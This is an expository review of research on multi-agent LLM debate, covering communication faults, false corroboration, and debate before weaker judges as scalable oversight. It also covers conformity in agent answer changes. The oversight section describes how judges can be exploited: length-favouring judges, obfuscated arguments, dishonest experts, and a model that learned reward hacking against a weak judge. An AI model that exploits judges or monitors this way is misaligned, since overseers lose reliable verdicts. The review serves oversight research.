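Even when an agent shares a private fact, it can communicate it badly. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied this with a simulated Lego task. Three directors each see one side of a target structure, and a builder who sees none of the sides must build it from their instructions. The builder ran on GPT-4.1-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini, and the directors ran on these or on small open models.

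Their analysis starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require messages to be true, relevant, informative enough but no more than that, and clear. For a message to be fully usable, everything in it must match the speaker's private information, and at least one thing must be new to the group. The listener must also be able to recover what the speaker meant, which they score as

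private facts stated / (all facts stated + private facts still unsaid).

If an agent has four facts unknown to the group and clearly states only one of them, it scores 1/4. A capable listener can make up for some faults, for example by picking the useful part out of a long message, but no listener can recover a true fact from a false statement.

| Fault | Possible example in the outage debate | Result in the Lego task |
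|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | "The log says 14:31." | Moves succeeded more often when directors described colour, size and layer correctly. |
| Irrelevant | "The vendor changed its logo last week." | Following instructions about a side that was already complete led to more failed moves. |
| Too much or too little detail | The whole log, pasted without comment | Longer messages made the older builder fail slightly more often, with no clear effect on the newer one. |
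| Unclear | "It was before that." | Putting two instructions in one message made almost no difference. |

VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that inaccurate messages do the most damage, followed by irrelevant ones, those with the wrong amount of detail, and unclear ones. They base this order on statistical significance, which reflects the strength of evidence that an effect exists, not its size. Their unclear messages, which combined two instructions, were also only mildly unclear. The order makes sense for critiques, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

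Much of the difficulty came from having to communicate. In 20 turns, GPT-4.1-mini teams completed a further 5.8% of the structure when each director saw one side, and 10.1% when every agent saw all three sides. A lone builder that saw everything completed a further 62.4%, although it also received a list of suitable moves each turn.

We can't tell from the study whether asking questions helps. The builder could ask for clarification instead of moving, but the analysis of failed moves counted every such request as a failure, even if the answer made the next move possible. In the one clear success, which comes from people playing the original game, a builder asked which block was green, learned that it was the bottom one, and removed the block above it. Questions should help most when an agent knows what information it lacks. In a hidden profile it usually doesn't, so a general question such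 as "What do you know that nobody has mentioned?" may be more useful than a specific one.

A tool for trying out moves, which estimates how much each move would advance the structure towards its target, did help. Without it, the GPT-4.1-mini teams completed only a further 1.4% of the structure. But few real teams have anything like this tool.

### One source that looks like several

Suppose agent B reads the log and reports that the failure came before the vendor's outage. Two other agents repeat this in their own words without opening the log. Another agent sees three messages that agree and mistakes them for three pieces of evidence. This is *false corroboration*, in which several agents repeat one source and appear to confirm it independently.

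Bayes' rule shows how much this can mislead. Suppose the fifth agent starts at even odds, and a report like B's is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent reports would make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the other two agents only copied B, the odds are still 4 to 1. If the fifth agent counts the copies as independent, it thinks there is about a 2% chance of error when the chance is really 20%.

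Copying can be partial. If all three agents open the log and read 14:11, they confirm that B read it correctly, but not that the failure happened at 14:11, because a slow clock would give them all the same wrong time. A second log that uses the same clock doesn't help either. D's time-server record helps because it is evidence about the clock itself. Agents running on one model can also make the same mistake without copying, which is a separate problem for votes.

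Agents in a debate can easily copy one another, since they rewrite their answers after reading the others'. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group a false claim about a news story and gave the others true facts from the story. By the end, 37.4% of the honest agents included the false claim in their conclusions. GPT-4.1 had recognised all these claims as false when given the whole article. When a false claim appeared early in a discussion, only 12.6% of final conclusions were free of it.

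A newcomer reading those conclusions would see several agents state the claim in their own words, though they all got it from one source. The experiment shows that a false claim spreads, but not whether agents trust it more because several peers repeat it. The DF-QuAD rule for argument graphs does make this mistake, giving an objection more weight when it appears in several wordings.

### What a critique should carry

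To prevent false corroboration, a critique should state the fact, its source and how sure the speaker is of it. B's objection might then read: "The payment log records the failure at 14:11. I read the entry myself and am sure of the time shown, but I haven't checked the clock."

The exact time lets other agents combine the fact with their own, as D could by checking that clock. Naming the log lets them look it up and see when two critiques rely on the same entry. The speaker should also say whether it read the source or heard about it from a peer. An agent that writes "B says the log shows 14:11" passes the fact on without appearing to confirm it.

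A single statement of confidence would be less useful, because B can be certain of the log's contents but unsure when the failure happened. If B states its confidence in each separately, the other agents know which part to check. C can then direct its reply about the clock at the timing, and it is clear that D's record settles a doubt B had already raised.

An agent can still invent a source or sound surer than it should, so someone has to check the log. The extra detail also takes space, and agents tend to drop details when they summarise. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence outside the discussion, but they have not tested this. If the record listed each fact once, with its source, repeating a fact would not count as more evidence, and a fact that dropped out of the messages would still be available.

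Such a record can preserve only what agents have disclosed. Li and colleagues tried something similar on their 18 tasks, adding an agent that summarised all the disclosed information after every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 17.3% to 71.3%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%, compared with 92.6% when every agent had to disclose its facts at the start.

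## Critique before a judge who knows less than the debaters

Often the judge is less capable than the debaters. Suppose the agents in the outage example report to a manager who must decide whether to blame the vendor but has never worked with server logs. A critique now has to convince the manager, and it no longer matters whether agent A concedes.

This is a small case of *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people, or weaker models they trust, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues proposed their debate game in 2018 for this purpose. When the judge's verdict is used as a training reward, a judge that approves wrong answers teaches the model to give them.

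### Three premises

The argument for debate before a weaker judge has three premises:

1. A false claim has a flaw, either in the claim itself or in the argument for it.
2. An opponent as capable as the claim's author will find the flaw and point it out.
3. The judge can recognise the flaw once someone points it out.

If all three hold, debaters lose when they make false claims and do best by making true ones. The manager could not have found the log entry, but once B shows them the entry, they can see that 14:11 comes before 14:20.

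The first premise holds for proofs, because a valid argument from true facts cannot reach a false conclusion, but most arguments aren't proofs. If the company had kept no log, A's explanation would have been a reasonable but wrong guess, and no opponent could have shown why it was wrong. True claims must also be free of apparent flaws, but some aren't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a programming task that asked for a series of dates with both ends of the range included. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but the automatic test expected nine, so a critic could truthfully tell the judge that a correct program fails the test.

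The second premise fails when the opponent misses the flaw. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates, the proposer answered 300 to a math puzzle about candies, which did not match the official answer. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed with the proposer.

Both debaters may also know that an argument contains a flaw when neither can feasibly locate it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *obfuscated argument*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that an opponent who doesn't know which part is false can only guess. If a claim rests on 100 smaller claims and one is false, the guess would be right 1% of the time.

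Some debate designs break a hard problem into easier parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains that in earlier versions, a dishonest debater can use little computation to force an honest one to solve a computationally intractable problem. The paper's new version lets the honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under certain stability assumptions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not find such obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in its debates, though harder questions might produce more of them.

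The third premise fails if the judge cannot follow the objection or responds to some feature of it other than its content. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both author and critic before a weaker judge. When critics had no length limit, their critiques grew much longer and they won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left critics less room to explain complicated objections.

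Smaller checks can make the judge's task easier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule. If the schedule breaks one of 50 requirements, a single check finds the problem only 2% of the time. More checks catch more errors, but each one could also wrongly reject a good schedule. If the organiser does each check correctly 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, all ten of ten checks would be correct only about 60% of the time. A critic that knows which requirement fails would save the organiser the search.

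### Consultancy as the comparison

Researchers usually test whether a critic helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model tries to convince a weaker judge of one answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023, and in their version the judge can also ask questions. In several early studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues report that judges in those studies were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate.

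That comparison favours debate, because a judge who always believed such a consultant would be right only half the time, however much the consultant knew. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses correctly 74% of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 74% of the time, which makes open consultancy a stronger baseline for debate to beat.

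### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues used the open version. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. There were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem, so the debaters had no private facts. The study compared three protocols:

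- In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution over two rounds.
- In debate, a critic running on the same model as the proposer first agrees or disagrees with the solution, and then both argue for two rounds.
- In the openings-only versions, the judge sees the solution, with or without the critic's opening, but no later speeches.

Elasky and colleagues scored each judge by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If 74% of solutions were correct, such a judge would have 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

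The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy, in hundredths of macro-F1. The last two columns, from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, show how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
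| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

For the first three pairs, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. The small changes for the other two pairs could be due to chance.

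Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says, not just summarise it. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether each one matters separately.

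The gain also shrinks as the judge improves. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler judge prompt reduced it from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with one as large as the debaters reduced it to 3.3, and making both changes left 1.9, which could be due to chance. The debate score stayed at about 0.84 throughout, while the consultancy score rose towards it.

In the three pairs that gained, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own, so asking the critic directly would have given roughly the same verdicts. A separate judge is most useful when the critic might be dishonest, but nobody had told these critics to mislead. They were free to agree with the proposer, and when they were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one.

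Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In these three pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

Rebuttals may matter more when verdicts are used for training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for convincing the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that its answers to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the answers got worse, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (*reward hacking*). With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a rebuttal made up for this.

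### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate corrects a judge's existing beliefs. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, read a debate about them, and chose again. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The second was that the government funded research into such flights and gave up when they proved unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

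The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general subject. Ninety-two of them answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a consultant assigned to either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

From these figures, we can calculate that people who read a debate corrected 35% of their wrong answers (the beneficial revision rate) and abandoned 11% of their right ones (the harmful revision rate). People with a consultant corrected 41% and abandoned 44%. Debate readers therefore kept more of their right answers, probably because one debater always defended the truth, but they didn't correct a larger share of their errors. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy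 fell slightly.

The debate readers changed a smaller share of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so they did not improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. Guessing could have raised their score, because they started below 50%, but it would have changed equal shares of right and wrong answers. Still, 57.6% is a modest score for a choice between two statements, and in groups this small it is not clearly higher than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

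The model judges started from a much higher level:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title is too broad, since GPT-5.2 did improve.

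Two other models improved when Carro and colleagues told the models to hold a general belief, which was true in half the runs and false in the other half. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while three other commercial models changed little. These results are hard to interpret because the judge's instructions were both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

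### What could reconcile the results

One explanation is that most of the models in the second study already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic must know better than the judge. It also fits earlier studies in which debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion.

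It doesn't explain why Gemma, which had the most to learn, did worst. A very weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments, so debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. But the gap was presumably largest for people, who did benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a weaker model may be a poor stand-in for a human judge because it may be too limited to reason about the arguments.

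The judges also differed in what they could check. A critic of a program can name an input that produces the wrong output, and the judge can work through that case. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater said Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, while the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge without records can only compare these claims with what it remembers.

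Finally, Elasky and colleagues let critics choose their own side, whereas Carro and colleagues always required one debater to defend a falsehood. The first experiment therefore measured the value of an honest second opinion. Carro and colleagues also measured how well judges resist a capable advocate of the wrong answer, which is closer to the subject of the original argument for debate. Neither study varied these factors separately, so none of these explanations is established.

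### Resolving a disagreement together

If weak judges struggle to choose between two capable advocates, the advocates could try to resolve their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea, which comes from human mediation. In each turn, two experts look for the *crux*, the disputed fact, step or smaller question behind their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides. In the outage example, B and C would soon find that their crux was whether the log's clock was slow.

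Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two expert models was right at first. The experts were either GPT-4o paired with Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 paired with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates used for comparison, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout.

The cooperative protocol did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions, with an average judge accuracy of 62.1% compared with 49.2%. The table shows its lead in percentage points. All leads of 8 points or more were statistically significant.

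| Test set | GPT-4o and Claude, GPT-4o-mini judging | GPT-4o and Claude, Gemma judging | GLM and Kimi, GPT-4o-mini judging | GLM and Kimi, Gemma judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | +3.6 | +15.9 | +8.0 | +27.5 |
| SuperGPQA | −3.6 | +12.7 | +24.5 | +20.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +3.9 | −6.8 | +26.2 | +21.2 |

Debate was a weak baseline here. After debates, judges scored slightly below the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two experts' answers. Judges who read arguments from two experts that never interacted scored 57.0%. Always accepting the better expert's first answer would have scored 64.6%, more than the cooperative protocol, though a judge would have to know which expert was better.

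The judge also had little influence on the cooperative results. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. When both experts settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never corrected it.

The outcome therefore depended on whether the experts changed their minds for good reasons. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4o gave up its answer in about 86% of turns when it was right and 87% when it was wrong, so its concessions were almost useless for judging whether the answer was right. Kimi K2 gave up 27% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. This difference may be one reason why the cooperative protocol led debate by an average of 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude.

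With stronger judges, the advantage reversed and debate did about 3 to 4 points better, though this was tested only on the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict itself.

Jiang and colleagues assume honest experts in their experiment. They argue that dishonesty would harm both protocols similarly, but debate keeps an honest opponent arguing to the end. In the cooperative protocol, a dishonest expert only has to persuade the other expert, because the judge will almost certainly accept whatever they agree on. A separate critic could examine the shared answer before the judge accepts it, but the experiment did not test this.

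## Why agents change their answers

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave up right and wrong answers about equally often, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions about which answers were right. How informative a changed answer is depends on why the agent changed it.

Suppose agent A blames the vendor for the payment failure, then rejects this explanation after reading that B, C and D all reject it. A might have changed its answer even without seeing any messages (*instability*), either by chance or because a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. It might have adopted its peers' answer just because they hold it (*conformity*). Or it might have responded to a reason, such as D's time-server record.

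A goes from "the vendor" to "not the vendor" in every case, so its two answers alone don't show which of these happened. To separate the causes, researchers have to run the same agent from the same first answer with nothing new, with only its peers' answers, and with both their answers and their reasons. Many studies skip the run with nothing new. Some also define conformity more narrowly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) counts only changes from a correct answer to the majority's wrong one, so an agent that the majority corrects doesn't count as conforming.

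A model can change many of its answers without any influence from peers. Hao and colleagues put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o three times each, with identical prompts, and two responses to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. When they then showed the model its earlier answer, it changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Agents asked to reconsider during a debate will therefore change some answers whatever their peers say.

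### The agent's own explanation

Agents usually write some reasoning before giving a new answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether that reasoning leads to the new answer or the agent has already settled on it. They ran debates among three copies of a small open model and picked out the cases where an agent changed its answer. They then cut off the agent's written reasoning at various points and forced it to answer immediately.

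With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of answer changes in debate were already made before the agent had written any reasoning, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without seeing peers. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% in debate and 35.4% without peers) and Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% and 12.6%). So in many debates, the agent's written argument supported an answer that the model already favoured after reading its peers' responses.

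Peers' messages contain only a few alternative answers, which makes the agent's next answer easier to predict and may explain part of the difference. The early answer was also not final. When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for another question, the gap between debate and reconsidering alone shrank from 43.0 to 4.6 percentage points. An agent that writes "D's record convinced me" may still have switched for some other reason.

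### Evidence and pressure

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two influences that can cause conformity in people. Under *informational influence*, people accept what others say as evidence about reality. Under *normative influence*, they go along with what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule, and may say things they don't believe. The two usually occur together, but the paper gives an example of informational influence alone, in which someone judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees.

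Deutsch and Gerard's experiment used a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Students had to say which of three lines matched another, and on two thirds of the trials the other participants all gave the same obviously wrong answer. Students sitting face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Students behind partitions, who answered by pressing a button, made 5.92. When Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, students behind partitions made 12.47. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group, while none of the students without the prize did.

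"Pressure" on a language model can only mean that certain features of the prompt change its answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that studies that count changed answers rarely vary these features, such as whether the answer is public or who will evaluate the agent. Ma and colleagues did vary who would evaluate the agent, by giving the vice-president control over the reviewer's ratings.

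*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models change their answers even without peers. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. The models abandoned 57.4% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to "Person 1" to "Person 6", 66.5% when the lines had no speaker, and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors. When the models were only asked to double-check, with no answer inserted, they abandoned 10.3%.

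Most of these changes did not require a peer, so the wish to agree with someone is a poor explanation for them. A model might take an unsigned line as the view of whoever wrote the prompt, but the harmful revision rate was 67.7% when the prompt presented the wrong answer as part of a corrupted log. A corrupted log is also a bad source, so it is hard to say that the models were weighing evidence sensibly. The rate was only 15.2% when the lines named an option that didn't exist, so the models were not copying just anything.

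### One agent, three conditions

Hao and colleagues used the three-run method on a large scale. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of these lacked later data, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions: alone, with its four peers' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning. Every prompt ended with the same request to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or any agent's reliability.

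Hao and colleagues assigned each pair to the first row of the table that fitted it.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Otherwise stable, but adopted a peer's bare answer | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Stable in both cases, but adopted a peer's answer after reading reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

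Another 1,687 pairs never changed, and 143 followed other patterns. The agent was therefore unstable in 37.0% of all pairs. In the 3,277 pairs that were stable without peers, the agent adopted a peer's bare answer 29.3% of the time. Agents shown their peers' answers changed their own in 2,436 cases, and without the no-peer condition, Hao and colleagues might have attributed all of these changes to the peers. But in 1,342 of these cases (55%), the agent also changed its answer when it saw no peers, though not always to the same one.

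Of the 487 changes that agents made only after reading reasons, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. The small excess of new errors could be due to chance. The count understates the influence of reasons because it excludes any agent that had already changed its answer after seeing an answer without reasons, even if the reasons would have persuaded it too. The group's majority vote was no more accurate when agents read reasons than when they reconsidered alone.

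The table may count some instability as conformity, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. Suppose an agent changes its answer at random 30% of the time, whatever it sees. It will keep its answer in the run alone and then change it in the run with peers 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). If the new answer matches a peer's, the agent counts as conforming. A second run without peers would have shown how often this happens.

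The 37% figure also applies only to questions on which copies of GPT-4o disagreed, where the model was probably least sure. On the questions that divided their own copies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' answers. Subtracting the rate without peers from the rate with peers would therefore give a negative measure of peer influence for this model, even though some of its stable agents did adopt peers' answers.

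### How many peers are right

An agent can copy a correct answer only if a peer offers one. Hao and colleagues tested how much this matters on 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had answered wrongly, keeping its answers when asked to reconsider. They used the answer key to construct four peer answers that gave no reasons.

| Peers with the correct answer | Agent correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
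| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, the other three peers all gave the same wrong answer, so the gain of 8.4 points comes from adding a single correct peer. The jump to 61.2% is also partly due to the wrong answer losing its majority at the same step. An agent that knew the answer could have accepted it from a lone peer, but these agents mostly went by how many peers gave each answer. That is sensible for an agent that cannot judge the answers itself, and the model found these questions hard. In the real exchanges, however, only 11.3% of the stable agents with a wrong answer faced a correct majority.

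### Sound reasons and plausible ones

An agent that responds to reasons may also be swayed by bad ones. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave an agent a correct "previous answer" and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The peer either gave only the answer, insisted that it was correct, added text that could fit any question ("this answer is a reasonable and appropriate choice"), or gave a plausible but false argument about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

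| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with an assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models followed the false argument more often than the empty text. Only GPT-4o followed the empty text more often than a bare assertion. DeepSeek followed it less often, perhaps because the text lacked substance. The messages differed in length, which could explain some of these differences. In a similar test with other materials, GPT-4o followed empty text hardly more often than a bare assertion.

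The high rates for GPT-4o should be read with caution because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o agents had already abandoned correct answers. In 193 of the 500 cases, the agent's real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer gave, so GPT-4o was returning to its own mistake.

Batra and colleagues measured how much a peer's answer and its reasoning each changed the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, a bare answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8. The peer's reasoning, without the final line that stated the answer, multiplied them by about 3.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. This share probably includes some influence of the answer itself, because reasoning often reveals the answer it leads to.

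Agents' answers also depended on who seemed to have written a message. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, without changing its wording, the odds that the agent gave the answer in it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model.

### Six peers who agree

Qu and colleagues showed four small open models messages from six simulated peers on 2,500 questions about logic, science and common misconceptions. The peers gave no reasons, only messages such as "I think this answer is (B)", so the experiment measures conformity and instability but not how models respond to arguments.

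Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with divided peers (the mixed condition), unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points, to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers raised the rate of beneficial revision by only 18.8 points, to 51.5%. In the researchers' statistical model, unanimous wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, and unanimous correct peers multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2.

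When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of the agents that were initially wrong ended up giving the peers' answer. Unanimous peers can therefore make errors more uniform as well as more common.

The models in this experiment changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, so the peers' answers did not cause every change. The rate ranged from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B.

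Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles such as "team leader" or "research director". When peers were divided, one title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When peers were unanimous, it raised each rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

In a further test, one to five peers had titles and backed one answer, while the rest backed another. With five titled peers instead of one, changes towards their answer rose by about 30 points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow authority whether or not it is right. But each added title also meant one more vote for that answer, from one in six up to five in six, so the number of votes could explain much of the rise.

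Batra and colleagues' results also suggest that professional titles are a fairly weak influence. Describing a peer as a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds that an agent gave the peer's answer by between 1.0 and 2.2, depending on the model. Describing the peer's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied them by between 1.8 and 6.7. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

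### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Qu and colleagues found that harmful revision was the stronger tendency, while Hao and colleagues found that beneficial switching exceeded harmful switching by 8.75 percentage points. One study used GPT-4o, which is much more capable than the four small models in the other. The studies also used different kinds of peers. Simulated peers can be unanimously wrong about even easy questions, whereas real peers running on GPT-4o tend to be wrong about the questions that are hard for GPT-4o.

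The baseline explains much of the gap. In Qu and colleagues' mixed condition, the correct answer already has three votes and each wrong answer has one. Making the peers unanimously correct adds three votes to the leading answer. Making them unanimously wrong is a much larger change, because it removes all three correct votes and gives one wrong answer five more.

Hu and Qu, who also worked on the first study, later used the same questions to measure both harmful and beneficial revision against a plain request to double-check. Six "persons" with the same wrong answer raised harmful revision from 10.3% to 57.4% (47.1 points). Six with the correct answer raised beneficial revision from 7.6% to 55.5% (47.9 points). The two increases are nearly equal, which leaves no asymmetry to explain, though Hu and Qu do not make this comparison themselves. They also added two smaller models and chose the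 wrong answer that was most plausible to each model, so this is not an exact repeat of the first study.

Questions that an agent first answers wrongly are also harder on average than those it gets right. Qu and colleagues give this as one possible reason for their result. Another is the lack of supporting arguments, since a bare answer may create doubt without helping a model solve the problem. Because of the difference in difficulty, a model could switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong at equal rates even if it accepts corrections more readily than errors on equally hard questions.

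Hao and colleagues compared the two directions among agents with equal peer support. The table covers agents that were stable without peers, and its beneficial rates include only agents with at least one correct peer.

| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasons | Beneficial, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
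| One | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

Beneficial switching is more frequent than harmful switching except when the agent has no allies, the case closest to Qu and colleagues' unanimous condition. The difference in that case could be due to chance when peers give only their answers, but the 20-point difference when they also give reasons is much less likely to be. Part of it may arise because a correct agent can go wrong by adopting any of its peers' answers, while a wrong agent can be corrected only by choosing the right one. An isolated agent with a correct answer is at real risk of abandoning it, so the two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

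### What a remedy has to do

An agent that never changes its answer makes no harmful revisions, but it also learns nothing from its peers. A remedy for conformity must therefore reduce harmful revisions while preserving most beneficial ones. Experiments in which the peers are always wrong cannot test whether a remedy does both. When Deutsch and Gerard had students behind partitions write down their own judgement first, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. But the group was never right when a student was wrong, so the experiment could not show whether those students would also have rejected a correction.

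Qu and colleagues tested two common prompts against both requirements. One told the model to think step by step before each answer. The other told it to reflect on the whole conversation after seeing its peers' answers, then confirm or change its own. The figures combine results from prompts with and without a titled peer.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers correct |
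|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Neither prompt reduced harmful revisions without also reducing beneficial ones. Asking agents to reason step by step removed 43% of the harmful revisions and 38% of the beneficial ones, and asking them to reflect removed about 36% of each. When peers were divided, step-by-step reasoning reduced only beneficial revisions.

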